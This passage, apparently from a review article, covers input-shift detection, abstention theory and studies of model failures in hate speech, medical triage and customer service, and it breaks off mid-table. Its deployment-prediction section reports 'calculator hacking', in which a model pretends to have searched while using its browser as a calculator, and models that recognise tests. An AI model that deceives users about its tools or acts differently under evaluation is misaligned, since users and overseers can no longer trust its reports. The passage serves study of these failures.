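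Some of the errors on real tweets were of kinds that HateCheck already tested for. Many of the harmless tweets with the highest scores mentioned someone else's hate speech. In one, the user asked who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". This is direct evidence that one kind of challenge input occurs in ordinary traffic, though Tonneau and colleagues do not report how often.

Other common errors had less to do with the challenge tests. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a sample were offensive but not hateful. The models also often missed hatred of political groups, which was common on Twitter but rare in the academic datasets. HateCheck couldn't have revealed this weakness, because it covers only groups such as women, Muslims and disabled people, and counts "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts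 as hate speech.

### Medical advice and customer service

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patient's style of writing affects a model's medical advice. They altered patient messages without changing the medical facts and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. Typos made the models change their advice on whether to manage a problem at home 7.0 percentage points more often, and more colourful language made them change it 12.9 points more often. Of the two, only colourful language reliably pushed this advice towards less care.

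A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with practising physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of the original cases, but agreement fell by 10.1 points when the patient wrote in a colourful tone. When the researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer had not changed, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, averaged over changes of tone and gender.

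The physicians' accuracy hardly changed on those cases, largely because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable. People can be sensitive to presentation too. When *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) presented cases as summaries or conversations, clinicians' recommendations changed about 20% more than those of language models. These studies also tested general or research models on edited texts, not medical products answering patients.

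OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 invented cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of its responses to emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that playing down the symptoms shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 10% of answers had recommended care that was not urgent enough without this cue, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 57%.

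The figure for emergencies is less reliable than it looks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from 33 of 64 responses to only four cases. In the basic version of those four cases, the product made one mistake.

The test also required the product to answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how this format affected other models. In an asthma case that language models had generated under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. On the original four cases, however, six models gave advice scored as not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt and in 50% when patients wrote naturally and the models answered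 freely. In every free-text error, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than an emergency.

Changing the format could therefore raise or lower the measured failure rate several-fold. Neither study recorded what happened to actual patients, and the product may have changed since the original test. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced its rollout to users in the United States in July.

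Evidence from people consulting a model suggests that the wording of their messages is only part of the problem. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the relevant condition 95% of the time when doctors wrote the prompts, 83% when patients wrote them and 64% when the information came out over several messages. When people used the models and made the final decision themselves, they were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

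Patients' wording therefore accounts for 12 points of the 61-point drop, and the longer exchange for another 19. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 to how people used the answers. The breakdown is approximate, since making the changes in a different order could give different shares. But it suggests that even a perfect detector of unusual messages would leave much of the drop, because a person can misunderstand or ignore a correct answer to an ordinary question.

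The evidence from customer service comes mainly from simulated customers. *ECom-Bench* (2025) reports that impatient customers often left before the model had the information it needed, and that customers who didn't know the technical terms made it harder for the model to use its tools correctly. The size of the effect varies by model. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), uncooperative customers barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, while Qwen3-30B handled them on one set of tasks but not on another.

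How well such results carry over to real customers depends on how realistic the simulation is. Simulated and human users can behave differently, so *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) runs the same airline and retail tasks with both. A detector of unusual wording may also miss the problem with an impatient customer's message, which can look ordinary but leave out necessary information.

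### Predicting failures in real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to check which tests predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. Researchers outside OpenAI usually lack access to such records.

The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, remove the last response from each and have the new model write another. A separate model then counts how many of the new responses show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model.

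OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The random sample correctly predicted it 92% of the time.

Difficult prompts may predict behaviour in deployment poorly because selecting them removes information about how common the failures are. Bowman raised this objection to tests built from a model's mistakes. A new model can do better on its predecessor's worst cases and still fail more often elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from a separate collection of standard evaluations as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations.

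However, OpenAI chose its difficult prompts because they had already caused misbehaviour, whereas McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to expose a particular heuristic. The study is therefore a warning about challenge datasets such as HANS and CheckList only by analogy. It also covers breaches of safety rules, not wrong answers in general, and excludes business customers and conversations with attached files.

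For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the random sample were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, not to changes in what users asked.

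The rate of 35.2 per 100,000 measures failure in use, which none of the product tests above can do. But it doesn't show whether unusual inputs are dangerous, because Williams and colleagues counted failures by the kind of misbehaviour, not by how unusual the user's message was. To test that directly, a company would have to measure both the failures and how unusual the messages were in the same conversations.

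Random samples also often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Constructed tests can reveal such failures before they happen in use, if someone has thought to test for them.

### Common and rare failures

A common difficulty can cause more errors than a rare one, even if a model fails on it far less often. If a rare construction appears in 1 message in 2,000 and the model fails on it 90% of the time, it causes 450 errors per million messages and adds about 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. If a common difficulty appears in 1 message in 10 and the model fails on it 10% of the time, it causes 10,000 errors per million messages and adds 1 point.

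A challenge dataset would make the rare construction look nine times as serious. If all errors did equal harm, a developer would prevent far more of it by repairing the common difficulty. (This leaves aside the cost of the repair, and of any answers withheld in the meantime.)

In this example, the rare failure matters more than the common one only if each of its errors does more than 22 times as much harm. That is plausible if the rare error is sending home a patient with a severe asthma attack and the common one is recommending an unnecessary appointment.

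An average over all users can also hide a failure that affects a small group. Suppose all the messages with the rare construction come from one user in 200, and each of these users writes as many messages as the average user. One in ten of their messages then contains the construction, which adds 9 points to their error rate. Something similar could happen with reclaimed slurs. Perspective wrongly flagged nearly three-quarters of HateCheck's examples of them, and the people most likely to write such sentences belong to the groups that hate speech targets.

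Past frequency is least informative when someone is trying to make the system fail. HateCheck includes hateful sentences disguised by spaces between the letters of a word, and Perspective missed 26% of them. If each new disguise had an independent 26% chance of getting through, a person who tried four would get at least one through about 70% of the time. That person could then reuse it and tell others, so a disguise that had hardly ever appeared in the service's traffic could quickly become common.

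## Theory: when abstaining is the better choice

Even when a failure is common or harmful, abstaining is not always better than answering. A system that abstains makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers, and each input it leaves unanswered takes up a person's time or delays a decision.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk. Kamath and colleagues plot risk against coverage at every threshold. They compare methods for choosing which inputs to answer by the area under this curve or by the coverage each method reaches at a chosen risk.

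Low risk alone means little, because a system could achieve it by answering only its easiest question. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to set the goal. A developer can set a penalty for each withheld answer, maximise coverage while keeping risk below a limit, or minimise risk while keeping coverage above a minimum. They prove that the same strategy is optimal for all three. The system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is above a threshold, and only the threshold depends on the goal.

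The risk-coverage curve depends only on how a selector ranks the inputs. A model that is overconfident on every input can still have an excellent curve if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. But a developer who sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of abstaining needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), is the optimal rule for deciding when to abstain if every abstention incurs the same loss. Suppose that an error incurs a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention α. If the model's answer to input *x* has a probability *r*(*x*) of being wrong, answering has an expected loss of *r*(*x*), so the system should abstain exactly when *r*(*x*) > α. The total loss is the sum over all inputs, so choosing the option with the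 lower expected loss for each one also minimises the expected total.

If a wrong answer costs a company £50 and a human check costs £10, α is 0.2 and the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value to point out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the exact probability doesn't matter. The number of labels also limits when abstaining is worthwhile. With the three NLI labels, the most probable one is right at least a third of the time, so a system with the correct probabilities should never abstain if α is above two-thirds.

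When some errors do more harm than others, *r*(*x*) becomes the expected loss of the best available answer. Suppose the loss is 100 for sending home a patient who needs emergency care, 5 for an unnecessary hospital visit and 2 for a call from a nurse. If the probability of an emergency is 3%, the expected loss is 3 for sending the patient home and 4.85 for a hospital visit. Both exceed 2, so the system should abstain and pass the case to the nurse, even though the probability that there is no emergency is 97%. The same holds for any probability of an emergency between 2% and 60%.

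All of this assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A model that sees only word overlap has an 11% chance of error on the 2,419 MNLI pairs with complete overlap. With α at 0.2, answering them all gives a total loss of 261 and abstaining on them all gives 484, so answering is the right decision if future pairs contain the same proportion of exceptions to the overlap heuristic. Abstaining becomes better once more than 20% of the pairs are exceptions. Half of the pairs in HANS are exceptions, but the model's confidence is still 89% because the overlap is the same. A stricter threshold for entailment would withhold these answers, but the developer would have to know that the proportion had changed to set it.

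### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Chow's rule differs from abstaining on every OOD input, which Kamath and colleagues call too conservative. If a model gets 30% of OOD questions wrong, abstaining on all of them loses seven correct answers for every three errors it prevents. That is worthwhile only if α is below 0.3.

The two rules can be connected with a short formula. Let *q* be the probability that an input is OOD, given its text. If the model's error rate is *e*ᵢ on in-distribution inputs and *e*ₒ on OOD ones, and nothing else is known about the input, then:

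*r* = (1 − *q*) × *e*ᵢ + *q* × *e*ₒ

With error rates of 5% and 60% and α = 0.2, the system should abstain once *q* exceeds 27%. If the error rate on OOD inputs is only 6%, *r* can never reach 0.2, and the system should answer even when an input is certain to be OOD.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs the model gets wrong, and that being OOD is only a proxy for error. It is also hard to say where OOD begins. One of their classifiers was 94% accurate on the original photographs, 80% when they doubled the brightness and 55% when they tripled it. A monitor that rejected every photograph of doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

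They then simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of datasets and networks. Even when the OOD images belonged to classes the model had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on ordinary images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

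Challenge datasets resemble the altered images because their inputs have correct labels that the model could give. BERT was right on about 97% of the HANS pairs where the heuristics work and 12% of those where they fail. Answering every pair would give an average loss of 0.45. With α at 0.2, using a perfect OOD detector would mean withholding every answer, for an average loss of 0.20. Withholding only the answers on the half where the heuristics fail would lower the average loss to 0.11.

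In some applications, accepting an OOD input may be a mistake in itself. For this case, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that the best selector adds the expected loss on in-distribution data to a multiple of how much more probable the input is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule of the same form. Both penalize every OOD input the system accepts, even if the answer is right. That makes sense for the request for meal vouchers, which has no correct label in a flight-booking system, but not for the actor and the judge.

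Some recent work on language models targets likely errors directly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question itself or delegate it to a stronger system. To create the training labels, they let the original model try each question five times, and count a maths question as solvable if any attempt succeeds. This is much more lenient than Chow's rule with α at 0.2, under which the model should delegate unless its chance of success is at least 80%. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would get at least one of five right 67% of the time.

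Training a model to judge its own ability can also change that ability. After fine-tuning on the labels alone, the models kept on average only 34% of their original maths performance, whereas reinforcement learning left their maths performance intact.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of a service's inputs are familiar and the model gets 5% of them wrong. The other 10% are unfamiliar, and it gets 60% of those wrong. If the model answers every input, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

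If a detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones, it flags 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125 of all inputs. With α at 0.2, abstaining on these adds 0.025 to the loss. If the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often within each group, the remaining errors add 0.043 on familiar inputs and 0.012 on unfamiliar ones. The total loss is about 0.080, roughly a quarter less than without abstaining.

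The result depends on both the model and the detector:

| Error rate on unfamiliar inputs | Share flagged (unfamiliar / familiar) | Error rate among flagged inputs | Cost of answering everything | Cost of abstaining on flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% / 5% | 40% | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| 6% | 80% / 5% | 6% | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| 60% | 5% / 5% | 10.5% | 0.105 | 0.110 |

In the second row, the detector is just as good at finding unfamiliar inputs, but abstaining raises the loss because the model handles them almost as well as familiar ones. In the third row, the model handles unfamiliar inputs poorly, but the detector flags inputs no better than chance. Abstaining on flagged inputs reduces the loss only when the model's error rate on them is higher than α. An AUROC cannot establish this because it does not depend on the model's errors.

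The assumption that the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often may be too optimistic for challenge inputs. When a heuristic causes the errors, the inputs the model gets wrong may look more ordinary than the ones it gets right. With the detector in the first row still flagging 80% of unfamiliar inputs, the cost would be 0.088 if it missed as many errors as possible and 0.068 if it caught every error on those inputs.

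The rarity of unfamiliar inputs matters more. With the same detector and error rates, abstaining is worthwhile only if these inputs make up more than about 2.3% of traffic. Below that, false alarms on familiar inputs do more harm than the prevented errors would have done. For a construction that appears in 1 message in 2,000 and makes the model fail 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.2%, even if the detector caught 80% of these messages. If each of these rare errors did 22 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the benefits of abstaining would roughly equal the harms at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

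A perfect OOD detector would lower the cost in the first row only to 0.065, because it would miss every error on familiar inputs. A selector that recognised every error, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, would lower it to 0.021.

### Rules that the training data leave open

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the problem of confident errors by not using confidence. They start with a known class of candidate rules that includes the true one and discard every rule that gets any training example wrong. The model uses one of the remaining rules, which may not be the true one.

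Their method also needs the inputs the model is now given, though not their labels. For each possible choice of inputs to abstain on, it calculates the largest loss the model could have if any of the remaining rules were the true one. The loss is α for each input the model abstains on, plus 1 for each answered input where the true rule disagrees with the model. The method then picks the choice with the lowest worst-case loss.

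Suppose the word-overlap heuristic works on every training example, so the training data fit both the heuristic and the correct grammatical rule. The model uses the heuristic, and the two rules disagree on 30 of 100 new pairs, as they do on the pair about the actor and the judge. If the grammatical rule is the true one, answering everything gives an average loss of 0.30 per pair. With α at 0.2, withholding the 30 disputed answers gives an average loss of 0.06 whichever rule is true. The method therefore withholds exactly those answers, even if the model is 97% confident in them and the wording of the pairs is ordinary.

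Abstaining whenever any rule in the class disagrees with the model would be too cautious. Suppose the class includes every rule that differs from the model's on exactly one input. For each of 100 new inputs, some rule disagrees with the model, but no rule disagrees on more than one of them. Answering everything therefore gives an average loss of at most 0.01, whereas abstaining on everything gives 0.2. Kalai and Kanade's method answers in this case because it compares whole rules.

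They prove that the expected cost per input is at most:

α × *D* + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*

Here *D* is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The method uses *n* training examples and *n* test inputs. The VC dimension *d* measures the complexity of the class as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If 10% of test inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest are distributed like the training data, *D* is 0.1. With α = 0.2, *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the bound is 0.020 + 0.004, or 0.024.

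The bound holds because Kalai and Kanade's method finds the choice with the lowest worst-case loss, so it must do at least as well in the worst case as someone who knew which inputs were of the new kind. That person could abstain on all the new inputs, for a loss of α × *D*. On the other inputs, rules that fit all the training data would rarely disagree, and the second term limits the loss from those disagreements.

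The distance *D* can greatly overstate the need to abstain. If users ask about only half of the topics in the training data, *D* may be 0.5 even though every question is familiar. Kalai and Kanade therefore also prove a tighter bound, which allows some inputs to be more common in use than in training.

Kalai and Kanade build on *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which proved guarantees for test inputs chosen by an attacker who knows the model. In their version, an attacker who replaces a tenth of the inputs can raise the guaranteed upper bound on loss by at most 0.1 × α, however unusual the replacements are.

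### Why the guarantee does not carry over to language models

The main obstacle is the size of the class. With MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the second term alone exceeds 1 once *d* is above about 9,700. A bound above 1 is useless, because getting every answer wrong gives a loss of only 1. BERT has more than 100 million weights, and the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its size.

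The method's steps lead to the same problem. To find the rule that makes the model look worst, Kalai and Kanade retrain on the original data together with the new inputs, labelling each new input the opposite of what the model predicted. If a rule can fit both, the training data do not determine the answer. This would be a useful check for the actor pair. But a large network can often memorise arbitrary labels, so it might fit the reversed labels for almost any pair, and the method would then abstain on nearly everything.

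The pure word-overlap heuristic gets MNLI's 261 exceptions wrong, so they rule it out. But a large network can also represent the same heuristic with those 261 exceptions memorised, which the exceptions don't rule out. A smaller hypothesis class would exclude such rules, but nobody knows a small class that is certain to contain the true rule for English entailment.

The theorem also assumes that the true rule determines every label without error, but annotators disagree about many NLI pairs. A chatbot can answer a question well in many ways, so it is unclear what the single true rule would be.

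Collecting unlabelled inputs is easier, since a company can record what its users send. But users expect an immediate answer, and Kalai and Kanade's method handles a single new input by putting it into an earlier batch and repeating the whole calculation. For a large model, this could mean retraining for every question.

Comparing several separately trained models is an approximation that takes less computation, but it would miss errors that the models share, such as those the 100 BERT models shared on passive sentences. The grammatical rule also fits the training data, but none of the 100 models learned it.

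### Limits on learning to detect

Detectors that only look for unusual inputs also have theoretical limits. Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no training method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every possible combination of in-distribution and OOD data, even as the training data grow without limit.

The difficulty is that all the training examples are in-distribution. Suppose a wording appears in one in-distribution input in 1,000. A detector should probably flag inputs with that wording if it appears in half of all OOD inputs, but not if it appears in one OOD input in a million. The training data are the same in both cases, so training on them can't distinguish the two.

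Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors of limited capacity and an infinite number of possible inputs, detection is not guaranteed to be possible even if no input could come from both distributions. Short texts form a finite set, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces allows about 10⁵⁷³ texts of 128 pieces. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty is not just in choosing a threshold.

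These theorems rule out a method that works for every distribution, but a method may still work well on particular data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones. A detector can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and with enough training data it rejects few ordinary ones.

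Challenge inputs are unlikely to meet this condition, at least if distance depends on wording. The two pairs about the actor and the judge use exactly the same words, and Gardner and colleagues could reverse a correct answer by changing "once" to "before". Recipes sent to a model that summarises news are more likely to meet the condition.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove a similar impossibility for selectors that must handle both errors and OOD inputs. Their remedy is to add unlabelled deployment data, which contains an unknown mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs. Arora and colleagues prefer detection to domain adaptation partly because a detector needs no data from the new domain. The impossibility result weakens that argument, because a detector may work without such data, but a general guarantee requires either the data or strong assumptions about the inputs it will receive.

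Attackers create a further difficulty. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector able to withstand every change up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size. Take a hate speech detector that always recognises the original message correctly and, after any two swaps of neighbouring letters, either classifies it correctly or rejects it. A classifier that withstands one swap can be built from it as follows:

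1. Run the detector on the altered message, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the message, try every other single swap until the detector accepts a version.
3. Use the label of that version.

The search always succeeds, because one of the swaps restores the original message. Any version it finds is at most two swaps from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. A message of 100 letters has at most 99 such versions to try, but the number grows rapidly if the attacker can make more swaps. For images, the search is generally impractical.

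Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, and many of the 14 later failed when tested. The theorem applies only when an attacker can pick the most damaging change from those that leave the correct label the same, such as misspellings. A detector that catches most accidental typing errors could therefore exist without a breakthrough in classification.

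## Experiments on detecting challenge inputs

The impossibility results rule out a detector that works on all data, but one could still work on challenge datasets. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues argue that models should abstain on detected OOD examples, then test two detectors on eight challenge datasets.

### What the two scores measure

They split the features of an input *x* into two groups. Background features φ_b do not depend on the label *y*, so *p*(φ_b | *y*) = *p*(φ_b). Semantic features φ_s depend on it, so *p*(φ_s | *y*) ≠ *p*(φ_s). They assume the two groups are independent of each other and classify a shift as background or semantic according to which group changes more.

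The confidence detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's probability for its preferred label:

*s*(*x*) = max over labels *k* of *p*(*k* | *x*)

The perplexity detector uses a language model that has been trained further on the inputs of the training set. For a text of *T* word pieces, its score is:

*s*(*x*) = exp[(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)]

This score is the geometric mean of the word pieces' probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 20 scores 0.05. Each detector flags inputs that score below a threshold.

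When Arora and colleagues used a text's total log probability instead of the average over its word pieces, long texts looked unusual just because they were long. A detector trained on full film reviews ranked nearly every single-sentence review as more ordinary than the full reviews.

Under these definitions, the confidence score cannot respond to background features. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*y* | *x*) is proportional to *p*(φ_b | *y*) × *p*(φ_s | *y*) × *p*(*y*). The first factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If "book" replaces "movie" in a review and both words are equally common in praise and complaint, the odds between the two labels stay the same. The perplexity score covers every word, so it does respond to "book". (The cancellation is exact only for a classifier with perfect probabilities. A real one may react to background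 features a little.)

Arora and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 200 features, where they could calculate both scores without estimation error. Each semantic feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, each background feature averages 0 in both, and all of them have a standard deviation of 1. The confidence detector stayed at chance however far the researchers shifted the background features. By a rough calculation, shifting 160 background features by half a standard deviation gives the density detector, which stands in for perplexity here, an AUROC of about 90%.

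For a semantic shift, they replaced some of the 40 semantic features with others that had carried no information in training. If half are replaced, the same kind of calculation gives about 99% for confidence and 90% for density. (The paper describes a larger overlap between old and new features as a stronger shift, which reverses its own definition.)

### Fourteen ordinary pairs

For real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2, an early language model of similar size, for the perplexity score. To estimate how well any detector could do, they also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains. They trained it on labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD data, which a developer would not normally have.

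The datasets are film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp), three NLI sets (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), and news and Wikipedia articles. In the two semantic shifts, the OOD texts belong to categories that the classifier never learned, so it has no correct label to give.

| Trained on | OOD data | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Oracle AUROC | Accuracy on OOD data (change, points) |
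|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Semantic shift** | | | | | |
| News, 5 categories | Other news categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | none possible |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Other Wikipedia categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 | none possible |
| **Background shift** | | | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 | 92.0 (−1.8) |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 | 94.4 (+0.6) |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 89.2 (−6.3) |
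| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 95.4 (−0.1) |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 99.8 | 88.9 (−9.3) |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 100.0 | 93.2 (−5.0) |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 67.5 (−22.6) |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 | 77.9 (−12.2) |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 | 82.0 (+6.9) |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 97.0 | 77.3 (+2.2) |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 99.7 | 80.4 (−4.4) |
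| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 | 76.5 (−8.3) |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but controlled tests on real text showed the same pattern. Detection with perplexity improved as the researchers appended longer unrelated passages to film-review sentences, and detection with confidence improved as they moved more news categories from the training data to the OOD data. The oracle is only a rough upper limit, since confidence beat it on the news categories.

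The confidence detector looks better when its scores are read alongside the last column. Its AUROC was at least 75.6% in the five background shifts where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven. The shifts that confidence failed to detect were mostly ones the classifier still handled well, so high confidence was justified in those cases.

A shift between genres in MNLI can be detectable yet have little effect on accuracy. Classifiers each trained on one of five genres scored between 81% and 88% on the other four. The one trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* was more accurate on every other genre than on *Slate*. Perplexity distinguished telephone conversations from *Slate* articles with an AUROC of 83.0%, so abstaining on the conversations would have withheld answers that were slightly more accurate than the classifier's answers on *Slate*.

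### Eight challenge pairs

Arora and colleagues then used HANS, six categories of the NLI Stress Test, and the film reviews that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues. The training data were IMDB for the edited reviews and MNLI for the other two.

| Challenge data | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Oracle AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semantic shift** | | | |
| Edited film reviews | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
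| Numerical reasoning | 27.5 | 75.8 | 99.7 |
| Antonyms | 4.5 | 55.3 | 97.3 |
| **Background shift** | | | |
| HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 | 100.0 |
| Negation | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 |
| Spelling | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| Word overlap | 42.4 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| Length mismatch | 19.6 | 51.6 | 100.0 |

Perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly, and confidence was moderately useful on the number test. On the other six datasets, the better of the two detectors had an AUROC of only 52% to 64%. To catch 95% of the challenge inputs in those six, the confidence detector would also have had to flag between 83% and 95% of ordinary inputs, so a system that abstained on flagged inputs would answer few of them.

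Confidence dropped along with accuracy on ordinary shifts but hardly dropped on challenge data, although earlier models had done very badly on most of the challenge sets. Arora and colleagues do not report their own classifier's accuracy on these sets. Their explanation is that a heuristic inflates confidence because the feature it relies on is still prominent in the challenge inputs, even though that feature no longer predicts the label.

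Under their definitions, word overlap is a semantic feature because it depends on the label in the training data. Overlap is complete in HANS, a value that is common in the training data and that the classifier associates with entailment. The relation between overlap and the correct label has changed, but the classifier cannot detect this from the input.

The word overlap and negation tests add only a few words to each pair. If a pair has 30 word pieces, each with a probability of 1 in 20, adding four with a probability of 1 in 200 raises the perplexity from 20 to about 26, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between pairs. In the actual tests, the scores were slightly below 50%, so the added phrases seem, if anything, to have made the text a little more predictable.

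Repetition can make odd text look likely, because a language model learns that a phrase that has just appeared will probably appear again. The length test adds "and true is true" five times, or about 20 word pieces. If their average probability is 1 in 2, the perplexity of the same pair falls from 20 to about 8, and the odd text looks more ordinary than real MNLI pairs. In the antonym test, the hypothesis is a copy of the premise with one word changed, so the language model predicts nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past this kind of detector.

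The detector's AUROC of 4.5% on antonym pairs means that it rated the antonym pair as more ordinary than the MNLI pair in 95.5% of comparisons, so reversing the detector would raise its AUROC to 95.5%. But this would also lower its AUROC on HANS from 98.3% to 1.7%, and a developer wouldn't know which direction to choose without examples of the inputs the system will receive. A developer could instead flag both unusually likely and unusually unlikely texts. That would catch many antonym pairs, but also ordinary pairs whose hypothesis repeats most of the premise. It would probably help little on the negation, spelling and word overlap tests, where the scores are close to 50%.

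The oracle shows that the inputs contained enough information to detect the challenge sets. It scored between 97% and 100% on all seven rule-based sets just by learning which words they contain, such as "true" in the length test. It scored 77.5% on the edited reviews, which were harder to detect because people had written them and changed as little as possible.

A developer who had such examples could train a detector on them, but it might recognise only similar ones. Li and colleagues found this problem with images. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for everything else that contained cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the third class but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. The developer could also add the labelled examples to the classifier's own training data. This raised BERT's score on HANS to 100% and would reduce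 the need to abstain.

### Detection and accuracy together

A detector can flag or miss a shift, the model can perform well or badly on it, and all four combinations occur. The AUROCs in this table are for perplexity.

| | Model mostly right | Model often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector notices the shift** | Yelp reviews, for a model trained on film-review sentences (AUROC 98.7%, accuracy 94.4%) | HANS, for a model trained on MNLI (AUROC 98.3%; BERT's accuracy was 55%) |
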